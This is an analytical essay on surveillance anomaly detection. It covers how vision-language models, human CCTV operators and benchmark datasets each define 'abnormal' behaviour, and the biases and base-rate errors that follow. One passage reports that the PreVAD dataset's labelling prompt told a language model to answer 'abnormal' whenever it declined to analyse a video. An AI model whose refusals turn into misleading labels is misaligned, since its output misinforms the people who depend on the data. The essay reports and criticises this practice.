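# Who defines abnormal when vision-language models flag human behaviour in surveillance

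## What does it mean for a camera to flag behaviour as abnormal?

Video anomaly detection software scores how far video departs from what someone treats as normal. When the score is high enough, the software raises a flag, which is an alert that singles out a moment, a place or a person. A human then decides whether to act on it. Railways, police forces and shops buy this software mostly because they have more cameras than their staff can watch. France's national railway, SNCF, has about 70,000 cameras and a few dozen people to watch them, according to the Comité d'évaluation's *Expérimentation de traitements algorithmiques d'images légalement collectées* (2025), the official evaluation of a trial France ran around the 2024 Olympic Games.

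Many products detect a fixed set of event types, such as a person on the tracks or an unattended bag, and the developer trains a detector for each type on many labelled examples. Researchers have also built detectors that need no list of events. They train a model on footage of ordinary days, and the model treats whatever differs as an anomaly. Ordinary footage is easy to collect, but Gao, Yang and colleagues (2025) warn in *The Evolution of Video Anomaly Detection* that such a model may class anything missing from its training footage as abnormal, and that a slight turn of the camera can severely degrade its performance.

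The newest products use a vision-language model, an AI model trained on images and text that can describe a picture or answer questions about it. Users type a request instead of picking from a menu. Jay Stanley, a policy analyst at the American Civil Liberties Union, gave some examples in 2025: a text message when the dog jumps on the couch, an alert "if someone is behaving suspiciously", or "alert me if a Black man enters the neighborhood". A surveillance system that takes its targets from such free-text requests is an open-vocabulary monitor. (Gao and colleagues use "open-vocabulary" more narrowly, for detectors that can name kinds of anomaly absent from their training data.) Stanley put the cost of running video through a commercial model at roughly ten cents an hour, so price is not much of a barrier.

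An anomaly definition is the statement, label set or body of example footage that determines what counts as abnormal for a system. Some systems use a closed list written by an engineer or a legislator, while an open-vocabulary monitor may use one sentence that a shop manager typed that morning.

### From the camera to the guard

A fixed camera above a station platform might record ten seconds of a man lying on a bench. The French trial was documented in unusual detail and shows what can happen next. Its software worked from a closed list, so the scoring step below comes from research on vision-language models, which the Comité d'évaluation expected the next generation of products to use. The other steps look much the same for both kinds of software.

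The software can flag a man lying down only if someone has chosen to run it on a camera that films him. SNCF ran it on at most 300 video feeds at once, out of 11,000 cameras in its Paris-region stations, partly because the vendor charged for one licence per camera.

A French decree of August 2023 allows surveillance software to flag eight types of event, including abandoned objects, crowd movements, a person on the ground after a fall, and movement against the permitted direction. The vendors had already trained their detectors on short clips marked as showing an event or not, and the software did no further learning after installation. For each camera, the vendor and the operator's staff chose the relevant events and drew polygons on the image to mark the zones to monitor, while an interior ministry official supervised. The team then ran the software on live video without acting on its alerts,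 and adjusted the zones and thresholds to reduce false alarms, according to a 2025 report by the Sénat, the upper house of parliament. With an open-vocabulary monitor, a one-sentence instruction can replace much of this work, and no official needs to be present.

The system then scores the clip. Benschop, Meo and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of Vision-LLMs in Surveillance Video*, tested a design in which a vision-language model writes a short description of the clip and a second model rates how strongly that description implies each label on a list, such as "fighting". The system picks the label with the highest rating. Adding a new kind of anomaly requires a new label but no retraining. Whoever wrote the labels and the prompt decides what counts as abnormal at this step, and so, less visibly, does whoever assembled the training data. The wording of the description matters a great deal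 because the second model works only from the text. "Man resting on a bench" and "man slumped on a bench" could describe the same footage but would probably get different scores.

The threshold is the score, count or speed above which the system raises a flag. Lowering it catches more real incidents but produces more false alarms, so no setting is neutral. In the French trial, the operators often set thresholds with their staff's workload in mind. Some required more than ten people at over five per square metre for a crowd density alert. RATP, which runs the Paris metro, set the speed that counted as a crowd movement so high that it received no such alert during the Olympics.

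The alert gave only the camera, the time and the event type. Nothing on the screen marked which part of the image had triggered it. RATP would have liked such a marking, but SNCF preferred its staff to judge the picture without being influenced by the software. Both positions are reasonable. Operators may never work out why a false alert arrived if nothing is marked, but a marking makes them start with the person the software flagged.

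At RATP, staff in a dedicated room checked alerts first, using neighbouring cameras for a second angle and working in pairs when in doubt. If the risk looked real, they contacted the security control room, which decided whether to send a station worker or a security team. French law requires a human decision. According to the Sénat, the software may only signal an event, and its output cannot by itself justify a decision about an individual or a prosecution. By contrast, PoliticsHome's *Test tube* describes alerts going straight to staff iPads at Willesden Green station in London, so the person who checks an alert may also be the person who responds to it.

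An offence report can also omit the software's role. One SNCF flag led to a formal offence report against a person who had entered a tunnel closed to the public. The report named the operator who saw the intrusion on screen but did not mention the algorithm, on the reasoning that a human had detected the offence.

### Four meanings of "abnormal"

None of these steps settles what "abnormal" means, and people in this field use the word in at least four senses. An act can be statistically rare, meaning it seldom appears in the baseline footage. It can break a rule, such as a law or a station's own regulations. It can put people in danger. Or it can look out of place, meaning an observer judges that the person or the act does not belong there.

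Detection software often combines rarity, harm and odd appearance in a single score. *MoG-VLM* (2026), a design for efficient detection, uses a language model to score a caption of each video frame from 0 to 1. The prompt covers unusual actions, dangerous situations, suspicious behaviour, violence, accidents and any visual pattern that deviates from typical footage. A score of 0.7 could mean that an act is rare, harmful or just odd-looking, and nobody could tell which from the number.

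Three ordinary people show how much the meanings of "abnormal" differ. The first is the man asleep on the station bench. Whether his behaviour is rare depends on the hour and the station, since people may sleep in a big terminus every night. Whether he breaks a rule depends on the regulations. He endangers nobody, though he may be ill, which would be a reason to send a medic rather than a guard. Most complaints about him would probably come from people who think he looks out of place. The French software had no category for any of this but still flagged people like him. It sometimes classified seated or motionless people, particularly homeless people, as abandoned objects, and its fall detector could not distinguish people who had fallen from people who had lain down on purpose.

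A woman cycling on the pavement breaks a rule in many towns. She may be a hazard, depending on her speed and the crowd. On a street full of delivery riders, she is neither rare nor out of place. A detector trained on footage of that street would not flag her, but one trained on footage of a quiet footpath would, even if the same law covered both places. Software that flags rare behaviour is a poor way to enforce rules, because people break some rules often.

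When Network Rail, which owns most of Britain's railway infrastructure, tried out AI cameras in its stations, the category "antisocial behavior" covered running, shouting, skateboarding and smoking, TechSpot reported from documents that campaigners had obtained. Smoking may break a rule, and shouting may come before a fight. Running for a train is common, usually breaks no rule, and mainly puts the runner at risk of slipping, so it should be easy to classify as normal. Its inclusion relied on a looser idea of disorder.

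*Cog-VADU* (2026) argues that video anomaly detection needs contextual reasoning and cannot rely on statistical irregularity alone. The runner is an example, since the waiting train explains why he is running. But context is hard to capture in a score, and *Conditional Compatibility Learning for Context-Dependent Anomaly Detection* (2026) gives a mathematical reason. Many detectors compress a whole image into an embedding, a single list of numbers that blends the subject with the setting. Two different pairings of subject and setting can then produce the same embedding while needing opposite labels. If a runner with a train at the platform and a runner without one have the same embedding, a detector that uses only that embedding cannot label both correctly. The paper proposes representing subject and context separately and training the model to judge whether they are compatible. This may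 well help with the runner, but it leaves open who decides which people are compatible with which places, which is the contentious question when the subject is a person.

### How many flags are right?

Whether a flag counts as a mistake also depends on what the system's owner meant by "abnormal". The Comité d'évaluation separates technical false positives, where the software misread the image (a bench classified as luggage), from operational ones, where it correctly detected what it was set to detect but nobody needed the alert (an authorised worker on the tracks).

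The false alarm rate is the share of harmless cases that a system flags. Stefan Axelsson defined it that way, as a synonym for the false positive rate, in a 2000 paper on detecting computer intruders that *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) revisits. The French evaluation uses similar words for the share of alerts that are wrong, which can be more than half even when the false alarm rate is tiny. SNCF counted 168 false positives among 270 abandoned-object alerts, or 62%.

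Suppose 100,000 people pass a set of cameras in a day and 10 of them are involved in real incidents. The system detects 90% of the incidents and has a false alarm rate of 0.1%.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real incidents | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Harmless passers-by | about 100 | about 99,890 | 99,990 |

Of roughly 109 flags, 9 are right, which is about 8%. *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025) writes the same result in terms of odds. The odds that a flag is right equal the detection rate divided by the false alarm rate, multiplied by the odds of a real incident before any flag:

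$$\frac{0.9}{0.001} \times \frac{10}{99{,}990} \approx 900 \times 0.0001 = 0.09$$

That is 9 correct flags for every 100 wrong ones. The system is indeed 900 times as likely to flag a real incident as a harmless passer-by, but reading that figure as near-certainty about any one flagged person is the prosecutor's fallacy. Most flags are wrong because the base rate of real incidents is so low.

Catching more incidents would hardly help. If the system caught all 10, 9% of its flags would be right. For half of the flags to be right, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.009%, or one harmless person in 11,000. Flags would also be right more often in places where incidents are common. With 100 incidents a day among the same 100,000 people, 47% of flags would be right. Almost anyone's presence in a closed tunnel is an incident, which is one reason such software works better there than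 in a station concourse.

A false alarm rate of 0.1% is a generous assumption. In network security, the 2022 review found that most machine-learning detectors still had false alarm rates of around one in a hundred, and only a rare few reached one in a thousand. Benschop and colleagues tested four small open vision-language models on clips that show either fighting or normal activity. The models were 82% to 86% accurate and wrongly flagged between 8.5% and 24.5% of the normal clips. At those rates, they would wrongly flag about 8,500 to 24,500 of the 100,000 passers-by each day. The rates would not carry over exactly, because the normal clips in a fight benchmark may look more like fights than an ordinary crowd does, and larger models may do better. Still, even the lowest of these rates would have to fall nearly a thousandfold before half the flags were right, and Benschop and colleagues judged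 such models not yet reliable enough for complex, autonomous surveillance.

The number of false flags also depends on what a vendor counts as a case. Software that scores consecutive ten-second clips processes 8,640 a day for each camera. At a false-positive rate of 0.1% per clip, it produces about nine false flags per camera each day, or roughly 2,600 across 300 cameras, even if few people walk past.

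An 8% hit rate may be tolerable when a false flag takes up five seconds of an operator's time, but it is much worse when the flag leads a guard to stop someone. *Evaluating the Contextual Integrity of False Positives in Algorithmic Travel Surveillance* (2025), a study of the screening of air and sea travellers, argues that even extremely accurate mass surveillance is bound to produce many false positives, and that these expose people to violations of their rights to privacy, non-discrimination and an effective legal remedy. It adds that the EU's courts and legislators have struggled to take the base rate into account.

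False flags can also fall unevenly. Disparate flagging is a difference between groups or places in how often a system flags comparable behaviour, and an average can hide it. Suppose that 1,000 of the 100,000 passers-by sleep rough around the station, and that their false alarm rate is 2% because the software keeps classifying them as luggage. The rate for the other harmless passers-by stays at 0.1%. The system now produces about 119 false flags a day instead of 100, and its overall false alarm rate rises from 0.10% to 0.12%, a change that few buyers would notice. If each day's chance is independent, a rough sleeper who is there every day for a month has a 45% chance of at least one false flag, compared with 3% for a daily commuter.

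## How did human camera operators decide who looked suspicious?

The base-rate problem affected camera operators long before it affected software, because they had to choose whom to watch in large crowds where very few people meant any harm. Sociologists first studied that choice among police officers on the street. Harvey Sacks (1972), in *Notes on police assessment of moral character*, asked how an officer can judge a stranger's honesty from their appearance. The officer wants to pick out as many of the criminals who come into view, and as few other people, as possible. In detection software, this would be a high detection rate and a low false alarm rate.

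Later writers call Sacks's answer the incongruity procedure. Officers learn what their beat normally looks like at each hour and take a closer look at whatever does not fit. A van backing up to a shop at seven in the morning interests nobody, but the same van might at three in the morning. In *Relations in Public* (1971), the sociologist Erving Goffman used the phrase "normal appearances" for the look of a scene that gives people no cause for alarm and lets them carry on while paying little attention to their surroundings. Goffman also saw that this look can mislead, since someone planning a robbery has every reason to seem ordinary. An innocent person who seems odd may have to make a show of being harmless.

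An officer who stereotypes stops people who resemble the officer's idea of a criminal, whereas an officer who looks for incongruity stops people who do not fit the activity, the place and the time. Britain regulated stop and search in the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984. According to Dixon, Bottomley and colleagues (1989), in *Reality and Rules in the Construction and Regulation of Police Suspicion*, the reformers tried to exclude stereotypes as a ground for suspicion but overlooked the incongruity procedure, which police culture values highly.

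An officer may stop a black man in a white suburb simply because he looks out of place, without holding any conscious view about black men and crime. Smith (2025), in *Categorizational Asymmetries in Context*, analysed a case in which an officer questioned a black student who was picking up litter outside his own residence. The officer never mentioned race. Members of the public could see the encounter as racially motivated, yet an inquiry could point to the officer's silence about race and find no proof of bias. Smith also quotes a 2002 study of American motorists by Meehan and Ponder, which found that police stopped and checked black drivers disproportionately in white areas, and did so more as the drivers moved further from "black" neighbourhoods into wealthier, whiter ones.

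### Three British control rooms

Clive Norris and Gary Armstrong asked the same question about human camera operators in *CCTV and the Social Structuring of Surveillance*. Their study of three control rooms ran from May 1995 to April 1996, and they gave the full account in their book *The Maximum Surveillance Society* (1999). They used invented names for the sites. Metro City was the commercial centre of a city of more than 500,000 people, County Town centred on the market square of a prosperous town of nearly 200,000, and Inner City was a run-down high street in a poor, ethnically mixed borough of nearly 250,000. Private security firms staffed the control rooms in County Town and Inner City, and an independent trust ran the one in Metro City, which was inside a police station.

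An observer sat beside one operator for each shift. The study covered 25 operators over 592 hours, on every day of the week and on early, late and night shifts. The observer logged a "targeted surveillance" whenever an operator watched a person or group for more than a minute, or whenever someone outside the room, such as a police officer or store detective, asked the operator to watch someone. There were 888 of these, an average of three every two hours. The observer could record the age, race and sex of the main person on screen in 711 of them.

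The operators had to be selective, since a system of 20 cameras produces about 43 million frames a day. Codes of practice told them to follow only people who behaved suspiciously but did not define suspicious behaviour, which their training treated as common sense.

Camera operators mostly watched young men. Men made up 93% of the targets. Teenagers made up 39% of the targets but less than a fifth of the population, while people over 30 made up 15% of the targets and about half the population. Black people's share of the targets was one and a half to two and a half times their share of the local population.

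Norris and Armstrong acknowledge that the people on a high street are not a representative sample of residents. A street of nightclubs at midnight has more young men than a census would predict. The reasons for each watch are better evidence because they allow a comparison among people the operators had already picked out. Norris and Armstrong classed 30% of the watches as crime-related, 22% as order-related and 36% as having "no obvious reason". They gave operators the benefit of the doubt by classing the watch of a youth crouching beside a car as crime-related even if he was probably tying his shoelaces.

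| Main person watched | Watched for "no obvious reason" |
|---|---|
| Teenagers | 65% |
| People over 30 | 21% |
| Black people | 68% |
| White people | 35% |
| Men | 47% |
| Women | 16% |

These figures look inconsistent with an average of 36%, which is barely above the rate for white people alone. The figures are consistent if the 36% covers all 888 watches, including those in which the observer identified nobody. The share would then be about 45% among the 711 watches with an identified person.

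The comparison depends on what the observers considered an obvious reason, and they could see the person's race when they made that judgment. That may have widened the gap between black and white targets, but it would be surprising if it explained a gap this large. The watches also differed in length, with three in ten of those on black people lasting nine minutes or more, compared with one in nine of those on white people (Norris, 1997, *Surveillance, Order and Social Control*, a report to the study's funder).

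### The operators' working rules

Norris summarised the operators' habits in seven working rules. Three of them concerned beliefs about which groups commit crime, conduct that operators associated with trouble, and knowledge of a person's criminal record. Beliefs about groups mattered most. Operators rarely knew anyone's record unless a store detective told them. Running and loitering drew their attention, though neither led them to much crime. This is relevant when a railway company lists running as antisocial behaviour.

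The other four rules judged people against the time and the place, much as Sacks had described. Operators watched people who looked lost, people who suddenly turned back, and anyone who seemed to be hiding from a camera or gesturing at it. They also closely watched drunk people, beggars, homeless people and street traders, a rule that would have covered the man asleep on the station bench. Norris attributed this less to crime than to concern for the town centre's commercial image.

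Operators at all three sites thought they could recognise a troublemaker by his walk, but their descriptions included both a raised head with a straight back and a lowered chin with a shuffle, so almost any young man could match. They also read a raised hood as an attempt to hide. One operator tracked a couple around a car park at three in the morning because the man had his hood up, apparently without considering that it was bitterly cold.

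A wrong guess did not necessarily change an operator's mind. Two operators saw two smartly dressed young men, one of them black, exchange a piece of paper and a high-five, and took it for a drug deal. They followed the black man to a clothes shop and trained a camera on the door in case he ran out with stolen goods. He turned out to work there. Another operator followed four boys, aged 10 to 12, into and out of a toy shop. He found no sign of theft but still told his colleague that they were "definitely up to no good."

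A minority of operators used openly racist language, and their colleagues and managers let it pass. But black operators also targeted young black people, so personal prejudice doesn't explain everything. In Inner City, the police officer who had set up the scheme told both shifts to prioritise black youths, drug dealing and street robbery. The operators therefore concentrated on one junction with a row of bus stops, where black teenagers gathered after school, and largely ignored the cameras covering the rest of the shopping area.

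Metro City's policy instead excluded some offences. The police liaison officer told the researchers that operators were not to pursue traffic offences or unpaid vehicle tax, because that would spoil the "feel-good" effect on shoppers. Norris and Armstrong point out that this shielded older and richer offenders. In both places, someone other than the operator had already decided part of what counted as abnormal.

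### What came of the watching

| Site | Cameras | Deployments | Incidents with an arrest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metro City | 32 | 32 | 9 |
| County Town | over 100 | 10 | 3 |
| Inner City | 16 | 3 | 0 |
| Total | | 45 | 12 |

About 5% of the watches led to a deployment and 1.4% to an arrest, mostly for fighting. The arrest rate doesn't measure how many suspicions were correct, because operators could not intervene or order the police to, and in 21 cases the recording probably held enough evidence for an arrest. Norris found that deployments depended more on how closely a control room worked with the police than on what the cameras showed. Weak suspicions also limited deployments, because an operator with no concrete reason for watching someone had little to tell a police officer.

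Norris and Armstrong use the arrests to argue that the targeting was inefficient. Teenagers accounted for 39% of the watches but 18% of the arrests, and black people for 32% of the watches but 9% of the arrests. People in their twenties made up the other 82% of arrests. This is much weaker evidence than the table of reasons, because the percentages match a total of only eleven people, two of them teenagers and one of them black. Even if black people had been arrested in proportion to how often they were watched, a group of eleven would include at most one black person about 9% of the time.

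The operators also did little to protect women from harm. Women made up 52% of the population but only 7% of the targets. In nearly 600 hours, the observers saw an operator watch a woman for her protection only once, as she walked to and from a cash machine. One in ten cases of operators watching women was voyeuristic. One quiet Monday night, an operator showed colleagues and police officers a couple arguing in the street, and the staff cheered and booed. When the man hit the woman, nobody went to help, although police did go out to lesser assaults between men outside nightclubs.

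The study covered only 25 people in Britain in the 1990s, so its findings may not generalise. Later work on British operators describes a similar profile, in which young, scruffy men who seem to be loitering get more attention than their numbers warrant. It remains unclear how well that profile predicts crime. In *Controlling CCTV in Public Spaces*, Sætnan, Lomell and Wiecek (2004) observed four control rooms in Norway and Denmark and asked whether cameras threaten more than privacy. *CCTV Beyond Penal Modernism* (2006) covers a public camera network in London, a mainline station and two shopping malls.

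Malls matter because of what Norris found about deployments. Where one owner employs both the operator and the guards, the operator doesn't have to persuade the police to act. Surveillance there probably ends more often with a guard approaching someone, including people who have committed no offence.

### Suspicion at the front door

Doorbell cameras have since let millions of householders do their own surveillance. Amazon's doorbell-camera business, Ring, runs an app called Neighbors, where owners post short clips with a title and a description. In March 2020 the researcher Dan Calacci collected more than 870,000 posts that over 650,000 users had published between November 2016 and February 2020, according to The Markup's *How We Investigated Ring's Crime Alert System for Police Departments* (2023).

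In *The Cop in Your Neighbor's Doorbell*, Calacci, Shen and Pentland (2022) studied public posts from Amazon Ring's Neighbors app. They modelled which features of a county predict heavy use of the app across the continental United States, using a regression that accounts for similarities between neighbouring counties. In Los Angeles, they also sorted posts by topic and ran a survey experiment. Users presented the people in their videos as criminal and suspicious, and a neighbourhood's racial make-up had a significant effect on how often its residents posted. The paper also reports "some evidence" that people use the app as a racial gatekeeping tool, particularly in white neighbourhoods that border non-white ones.

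That last pattern is expected under the incongruity procedure, since residents on such a border often see people they regard as out of place. But the evidence is only suggestive, because border neighbourhoods may also differ from others in crime, traffic or the number of people with a camera, and a comparison between neighbourhoods cannot fully separate these causes.

A post does not have to report an offence. Suspicious behaviour was the second most common subject in the Los Angeles data, after package theft, according to Just Tech's *Is the Next Misinformation Crisis Fear-Based and Local*. Ring also emailed posts to the police. By September 2023 it had partnerships with 2,604 American police departments, according to The Markup's *Accidental Spies* (2023). The reporters contacted 24 people whose posts had reached Los Angeles officers. Three replied, and none of them had known that the police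 were receiving their posts.

Judgements like these could end up in software. *As an AI Language Model, "Yes I Would Recommend Calling the Police"* (2024), which tested language models on Ring videos, reports that Amazon has filed patents for using face recognition to compile a database of "suspicious persons" from Ring videos. It also reports that in 2023 the US Federal Trade Commission accused Amazon of training algorithms on Ring footage without consent.

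### Would software be fairer?

The sociologist David Lyon popularised the term "social sorting" for this kind of practice in *Surveillance as Social Sorting*, a collection he edited in 2003. Organisations gather data about people to place them in categories, then treat each person according to their category. Stephen Graham and David Wood argued in *Digitizing Surveillance* (2003) that computers change the scale of this sorting and move it into code. They thought the technology could serve different ends, but expected existing inequalities and commercial pressure to shape how organisations used it.

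In *Picturing Algorithmic Surveillance* (2004), a case study of face recognition, Lucas Introna and David Wood called the technology "silent" because it works in the background, needs no cooperation from the people it processes, and is obscure even to most of its users. Tests at the time had found that such systems identified men more reliably than women, and older people more reliably than younger ones. A person on a watchlist whom the software recognises easily is more likely to set off an alarm, even if nobody intended that. This selection is also harder to observe than a camera operator's, because someone sitting beside the operator could see him follow a hooded man around a car park, but nobody can watch software apply a threshold.

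Norris and Armstrong's field notes still offer plenty of support for replacing operators with software. Software would not zoom in on women out of boredom on a quiet Monday night, or hold a grudge against teenagers. It can score all 43 million frames, and it applies the same calculation to every person. It is also far easier to test, because researchers can show it the same street twice with only a coat or a skin colour changed, which might take an afternoon. They could not do this with human operators, and learning how 25 of them behaved took 592 hours.

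The sociological research gives the least reason to doubt the point about fatigue, because tired operators do miss things. But their limited attention also restricted the harm they could do. Norris thought the small number of deployments had limited the systems' power to exclude people from town centres. Software can apply a rule about running or loitering to everyone on every camera, so a bad rule will produce far more pointless suspicion than a few operators could.

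The claim that software treats everyone by one rule is weaker. An evenly applied rule about hoods still falls on the people who wear hoods, and software that ran only at Inner City's bus stops would have watched the same teenagers. A rule that looks for incongruity has a further problem, which a little arithmetic makes plain. A detector that learns from ordinary footage can score a scene $x$ by how improbable it is:

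$$s(x) = -\ln p(x)$$

Suppose the detector represents both what a person does, $b$, and what the person looks like, $a$, and that the two are unrelated in the training footage. The score then splits into two parts:

$$s(x) = -\ln p(b) - \ln p(a)$$

If two people do the same thing on a street where 95% of passers-by look like one of them and 5% look like the other, appearance adds 0.05 to the score of the person in the majority and 3.0 to the score of the person in the minority. The gap is as large as if the second person had done something 19 times rarer. If the proportions were reversed, the scores would swap. The rule does not include race, and the software applies it identically to both people, yet the result resembles what Meehan and Ponder found among police officers.

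A designer can avoid this by giving the detector only the positions of a person's joints, which removes most of the appearance term. Joint positions still capture how people walk, so the detector could score someone with a limp as unusual. Real detectors also don't follow this formula exactly. Some learn to ignore appearance to a degree, which has to be measured by testing each product.

The best argument for software is therefore that it can be tested, as the French trial shows. The software mistook homeless people for abandoned objects, an error that required no prejudiced operator and might have gone unnoticed without an official count. But such a test needs access to the software, which a vendor can refuse, and a trustworthy record of which alerts were right. Arrests are a poor record, since they partly reflect where the police were already looking. Police deployments are no better. An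 evaluator who relied on them for that quiet Monday night would have marked software correct for ignoring a man hitting a woman.

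## Who defined abnormal in the datasets?

Researchers test detectors on benchmark datasets, which are collections of video in which someone has already marked the abnormal parts. Different teams run their detectors on the same clips and compare the scores. The people who mark the clips define what counts as abnormal, and every team that trains or tests on those clips adopts their definition. Ramachandra and Jones wrote in an early version of *Street Scene* (2019) that, in the research community, the creator of a dataset determines which events count as anomalous.

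### Learning from ordinary footage

Training on ordinary footage alone is called one-class training, or semi-supervised training in many papers. A common design asks the model to predict each frame of video from the frames before it. If $x$ is the real frame and $\hat{x}$ the predicted one, the anomaly score is the size of the error:

$$s(x) = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2$$

A model that has seen many pedestrians predicts them well. *Video Anomaly Detection with Semantics-Aware Information Bottleneck* (2025) shows a prediction failing when a cyclist appears in Ped2, a set of clips of a walkway at the University of California, San Diego (UCSD). The training clips contain no bicycles, and the bicycle moves faster than a walker, so the predicted frame is blurred around the rider, with pixels missing. This raises the anomaly score, which is calculated without any measure of danger or reference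 to the walkway's rules.

Local rules can still shape what counts as abnormal. Ramachandra and Jones train a separate model for each camera because a model trained on footage from many places cannot learn that one particular lawn is off limits. The only sign of the rule is that nobody walks there in that camera's footage. The single-camera model therefore cannot distinguish a lawn that people must not cross from one that nobody happened to cross during recording.

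### Learning from labelled crimes

Sultani, Chen and Shah (2018), in *Real-world Anomaly Detection in Surveillance Videos*, doubted that anyone could collect every kind of normal behaviour. They instead used weakly supervised training on both normal and anomalous videos, with a single label for each video showing whether it contains an anomaly somewhere.

The software cuts each video into a fixed number of segments, and the model gives each segment a score $f$. Training then compares the highest-scoring segment of an anomalous video, $V_a$, with the highest-scoring segment of a normal one, $V_n$:

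$$\ell = \max\left(0,\; 1 - \max_i f(V_a^i) + \max_i f(V_n^i)\right)$$

If those two segments score 0.7 and 0.4, the loss is 0.7, and training pushes the first score up and the second down. Two further terms favour scores that change smoothly over time and stay low for most of the video, since real incidents tend to be short.

This saves a lot of labour, because nobody has to mark when a robbery begins. But the model then has no label for which segment shows the robbery, so it can use anything that separates the two sets of videos. If the robbery videos show more shop counters than the normal ones do, a shop counter may raise the score.

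Rarity also affects what this design flags as abnormal. *Detection of Object Throwing Behavior in Surveillance Videos* (2024) reports two false alarms in a normal video showing a fire truck, and attributes them to the small number of fire trucks in the normal training videos.

### Eight label sets

The table covers eight widely used datasets. Most of the sizes come from *Language-Guided Open-World Video Anomaly Detection Under Weak Supervision* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2025), which also introduced PreVAD, the largest of the eight.

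| Dataset | Size | Source of the footage | What counts as abnormal |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUHK Avenue | 37 clips, 47 abnormal events | One camera on a Hong Kong campus | Throwing paper or a bag, running, loitering, a child skipping, walking the wrong way |
| ShanghaiTech | 437 clips, 130 abnormal events | 13 cameras on a campus in China | Cycling, skateboarding, running, chasing, fighting, vehicles in pedestrian areas |
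| Street Scene | 81 clips, 205 abnormal events | One camera above a two-lane street; authors based in the US | 17 types, including jaywalking, loitering and a dog on the pavement |
| UCF-Crime | 1,900 videos, half of them abnormal | YouTube and LiveLeak, searched in several languages | 13 types, including robbery, shoplifting, vandalism and arrest |
| XD-Violence | 4,754 videos, 2,405 abnormal | Web videos and films | Abuse, car accidents, explosions, fighting, riots, shootings |
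| UBnormal | 543 videos, 278 abnormal | 3D animation of 29 scenes | 22 types, including running, sleeping, dancing and jaywalking |
| MSAD | 720 videos, 240 abnormal | Web videos of 14 kinds of place | 55 types, 35 of them involving people |
| PreVAD | 35,279 videos, 11,979 abnormal | Web videos, older video collections, live streams | 35 types, from sports mishaps to war |

The first three datasets record how people behave in a few places. The Chinese University of Hong Kong illustrates Avenue's anomalies with a "strange action", an "abnormal object" and someone going in the "wrong direction", though pedestrian avenues rarely have an official direction. ShanghaiTech University's *ShanghaiTech Campus dataset (Anomaly Detection)* adds chasing and brawling because earlier datasets lacked sudden movement. Cycling counts as abnormal there because the cameras film paths where people walk.

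In Street Scene, a cyclist is normal in the bike lane and anomalous outside it. The labellers marked 42 "biker outside lane" anomalies, counting only cyclists who were completely outside the lane and not touching the line. Jaywalking is the largest class, with 61 cases, although crossing a road wherever you like is mostly legal in Britain. Loitering is the third largest, with 36, and the early version of the paper explains the label as "pedestrians stopped on the sidewalk". People who have stopped at a parking meter count as normal.

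These labels depend partly on how Ramachandra and Jones chose their 46 training clips, not only on what was rare on the street. The clips had to meet written conditions, such as that people on the pavement walk, jog or push a stroller in one direction. These conditions excluded jaywalking from the training clips. It appears 61 times in the 35 test clips, so it was probably not unusual on the street, though they may have favoured test clips that showed it. Other labels come from rarity alone, such as those for two people sitting on a bench, eight cases of a worker in the bushes and one of a parking attendant writing a ticket.

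Mantini, Li and Shah (2020) built the *ADOC* dataset from 24 hours of video recorded by one camera at the University of Houston. In *A Day on Campus*, they concede that anomalies in surveillance video "are not well defined", and they define them as statistically rare events. Yet their list of anomalies includes 238 cases of someone riding a bike, about one every six minutes, and 58 of people having a conversation.

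The *NWPU Campus dataset* covers 43 scenes at a Chinese university and has 28 classes of anomaly, including loitering, crossing a lawn, dogs and "protest", the most political label in these datasets. A few classes are marked as dependent on the scene, such as cycling on a footpath and taking photographs in a restricted area. Protest is not one of them, so a detector has to flag every demonstration in the test clips to get a perfect score.

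### Labels from the web

For UCF-Crime, Sultani and colleagues chose 13 types of event for their significant effect on public safety. This choice is much easier to defend than a rule about lawns, since hardly anyone thinks a shooting is normal. "Arrest" fits less well because it describes what the police do. A model trained on it may learn to treat uniformed officers holding someone as a sign of trouble, which may be useful to an operator but is weak evidence of what the person did.

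Ten trained annotators found the videos by searching YouTube and LiveLeak for phrases such as "car crash", using Google Translate to search in several languages. The people who uploaded the videos therefore helped define what counted as abnormal when they chose the titles. The annotators also discarded videos in which the anomaly was unclear. This keeps the labels clean but removes the cases that are hardest for a control room, such as the two men whose exchange of a piece of paper looked like a drug deal to British operators.

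Uploaders also trim their videos. Liu and colleagues found that abnormal events fill more than 70% of the running time in 42% of MSAD's test videos and 39% of PreVAD's. A station camera, by contrast, records hours in which little happens.

PreVAD used software for some of the judgement. It drew on accident compilations, violence videos, driving vlogs, public webcams and traffic cameras from places including Manchester, California and Shanghai. One model described each video in words, and a large language model then used the description to decide whether the video was normal or abnormal. The prompt for the second model named any type of accident as an anomaly. It also told the model to answer "abnormal" whenever its ethical guidelines kept it from giving an analysis, so a video could be labelled abnormal because the model refused to analyse it. Seven annotators then sorted the abnormal videos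 into categories and removed poor ones, which should have caught some of the errors.

In the quality check, three annotators rated only how well the written descriptions matched 200 of the videos. They agreed closely (0.80 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement), but people can agree that "a man knocks over a bin" describes a clip accurately and still disagree about whether knocking over a bin is abnormal.

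*UBnormal* (2021) uses animated videos rather than footage found by searching, so its creators had to decide for themselves what counted as normal and abnormal. They list seven activities as normal in every scene, including yelling. The abnormal activities include dancing, sleeping, "walking injured", "shuffling" and having a seizure. The last three are reasons to help someone, and some could be a person's ordinary way of moving.

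### One jogger, two datasets

Suppose a woman jogs along a pavement, stops to catch her breath, then sits down on a bench.

| What she does | Street Scene | UBnormal |
|---|---|---|
| Jogs along the pavement | Normal | Abnormal ("running") |
| Stands still | Abnormal ("loitering") | Normal ("standing") |
| Sits on the bench | Abnormal ("person sitting on bench") | Normal ("sitting") |

A detector that perfectly matches one dataset's labels gets every step wrong by the other's. The first row depends on treating a jog as a run, which is disputable. The bench example avoids this problem because UBnormal lists sitting as normal in all scenes, while Street Scene lists it as an anomaly.

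The labels differ because the two teams used "abnormal" differently. Sitting is abnormal in Street Scene because it never occurs in the training clips, while UBnormal starts from a list of actions that applies everywhere. Neither approach is careless, but the woman endangers nobody, and a buyer who knew only that a detector did well on "abnormal behaviour" could not tell which of her actions would cause it to alert a guard.

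### Rare but harmless

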